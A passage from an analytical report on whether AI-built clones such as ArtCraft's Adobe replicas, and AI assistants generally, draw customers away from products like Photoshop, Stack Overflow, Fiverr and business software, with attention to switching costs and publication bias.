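| VectorCraft | Adobe Illustrator | 371,000 | 88 | 62% |
| PdfCraft | Adobe Acrobat Pro | 195,000 | 149 | 49% |
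| WordCraft | Microsoft Word | 155,000 | 45 | 60% |
| GridCraft | Microsoft Excel | 114,000 | 40 | 50% |
| CADCraft | Autodesk AutoCAD | 146,000 | 29 | 38% |

PhotoCraft had the most code and the most contributors, but its self-rating for completeness was lower than most of the others, so the amount of code is a poor guide to how finished a program is. The self-ratings are also rough. WordCraft's was 60 percent within a week of its code going online.

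A rating of 50 percent is also hard to convert into a number of possible customers. If each function had an independent 50 percent chance of working, someone who needed three functions would have a one-in-eight chance of finding all of them, and someone who needed ten about one in a thousand. Developers usually build the most common functions first, so occasional users should have better odds, but professionals, who pay Adobe the most, would still be the last able to switch.

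Popular AI (2026) tested the programs in *ArtCraft review* and reached a similar verdict: "not yet for most professional users". PhotoCraft could do real image editing, VectorCraft managed ordinary drawing jobs, and PdfCraft handled everyday tasks. But performance was uneven, professional features were missing, and some functions worked only in simple demonstrations.

ArtCraft was more confident in its own advertising. On its *PhotoCraft* page, it promised that Photoshop users would need "no retraining" and reported that 134 of 135 layered image files came out identical after the program opened and saved them. This usefully tests whether PhotoCraft damages files, but not whether it can edit them, because a program that kept a copy of the original file and wrote it back unchanged would get a perfect score.

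The developer had told Reddit users to expect roughly complete parity with Adobe's programs within a month, then admitted on the forum Hacker News that the project was not "anywhere close to ready". According to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026), the project's roadmap estimated that full parity would take another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours. Twenty agents running continuously would complete that work in five to nine days.

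More than a month later, in late November, ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* page still listed all seven of the original Adobe clones as "early alpha" or "in development". Some of the effort had gone into new programs, which brought the suite to seventeen. But the slow progress also suggests that the estimate left out work that adding agents doesn't speed up much, such as learning what professional users need and where the programs fall short.

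By October 12, the programs had drawn problem reports or requests from more than 2,000 outsiders and about 4.1 million file downloads, including automatic updates. Nobody has shown that any of these users cancelled an Adobe subscription. Photoshop has had a free rival, GIMP, since the 1990s, and Adobe has grown enormously in that time. PhotoCraft would have to do much better than GIMP to take many customers from Adobe, though it has had only weeks to do so.

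### Products whose users did leave

New questions on Stack Overflow fell 99.1 percent between 2022 and September 2026, according to Malo and colleagues. The monthly number had peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014, long before ChatGPT was released.

The earlier decline explains only a small part of the later one. Between 2017 and 2022, monthly questions fell by 36.7 percent, or about 9 percent a year. At that rate there would still have been about 78,000 a month in 2026, nearly 80 times the actual number. Malo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found questions fell further on Stack Overflow than on comparison forums after ChatGPT's release. AI is therefore very likely the main reason so few questions are now asked.

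Asking a question on Stack Overflow is free, though. The company earns money in other ways, such as selling businesses a private version of the site, so a 99 percent fall in questions doesn't mean a 99 percent fall in revenue.

Freelance marketplaces are closer to business software because their customers pay. Fiverr lost more than a fifth of its active buyers in a year, but spending per buyer rose, according to Malo and colleagues. This would make sense if people with small, simple jobs were the first to use AI instead. At Upwork, the total value of work fell by only 3.6 percent, a measure of operating profit rose by 12.3 percent, and the company reported more work related to AI. Both companies' shares had lost much of their value before coding agents arrived, so AI is probably not their only problem.

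Demirci and colleagues, whom Malo and colleagues also cite, found that demand for freelance work that is easy to automate fell relative to demand for work that needs manual skills. This supports the idea that AI caused some of the loss, because a general slump in freelancing would have affected both kinds of work.

Stack Overflow's users and Fiverr's buyers could leave easily because they decided each time whether to use the site, left no records behind, and could often judge the AI's output within minutes. The table compares them with customers of two kinds of software.

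| | Question on Stack Overflow | Small job on Fiverr | PDF editor | Sales database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to move | None | None | Little or none | Years of shared records |
| Who decides | One person | One person or a small firm | One person or a team | Several departments |
| Time to notice a mistake | Minutes | Minutes to days | Minutes | Possibly months |
| Commitment | None | One job | A month or a year | Often one to three years |

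A simple tool such as a PDF editor or a paraphrasing program has most of the same weaknesses. Its customers can try an AI assistant on one document, compare the results, and cancel their subscription at the end of the month. A sales database has almost none of these weaknesses, because a company can't try out a new system by moving one salesperson's deals to it for an afternoon. These differences could shrink if agents learn to move and check data reliably, as Tatyana Mamut expects.

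Stack Overflow also had a weakness that most business software lacks. People went there for answers from other programmers, so every expert who left made the site less useful to everyone else. A payroll program works just as well after half its customers leave, at least until the vendor can no longer afford to maintain it. A fall of 99 percent is therefore a poor forecast even for a product that is very exposed to AI.

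### Why these cases became public

By their founder's account, the ten people at IDX replaced expensive specialised programs. If that is accurate, it isn't only large companies that can do this. The case doesn't show how many other firms could do the same, because people hear about such cases when they are unusual.

Suppose 1,000 companies try to replace a product with a program of their own. Fifty succeed, and 20 of those tell a reporter. The other 950 give up, and only one of those tells a reporter. Readers then see 20 successes and one failure, although 95 percent of the attempts failed. They could see the same coverage if 950 of the companies had succeeded.

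Failed replacements are particularly hard to find. In *Klarna Claims AI Will Replace Workday* (2024), Bersin wrote that many companies much bigger than Klarna had tried to build such systems, "only to retreat to vendor solutions". He also questioned whether it made sense to assign talented engineers to copy mature products. He was describing attempts made before coding agents, and named examples since then are scarce. That scarcity is weak evidence that companies no longer go back to vendors, since executives gain nothing by announcing that they have done so.

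Vendors also keep their failures quiet. The Next Web describes an unnamed software company that lost $2.8 million in renewals in the 18 months after it put AI first. Its existing customers had been paying 8 percent more each year and ended up paying 6 percent less. The article attributes the losses to managers who built AI features and neglected those customers. If that is right, absorption takes more than good AI features, but nobody outside the company can check the explanation.

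The people who describe these cases usually have a commercial interest in them. Klarna was about to sell shares, Neo4j sells databases, and ArtCraft wanted users. Berger Cabral works for airfocus, a Lucid brand that sells product-management software, so her employer benefits if readers decide not to build their own. The most credible statements went against the speaker's or publisher's interest. Siemiatkowski weakened Klarna's story about AI by admitting that the company had bought other SaaS, ArtCraft rated its own programs about half ready, and Nelson said on a software vendor's website that he was right to build his own software.
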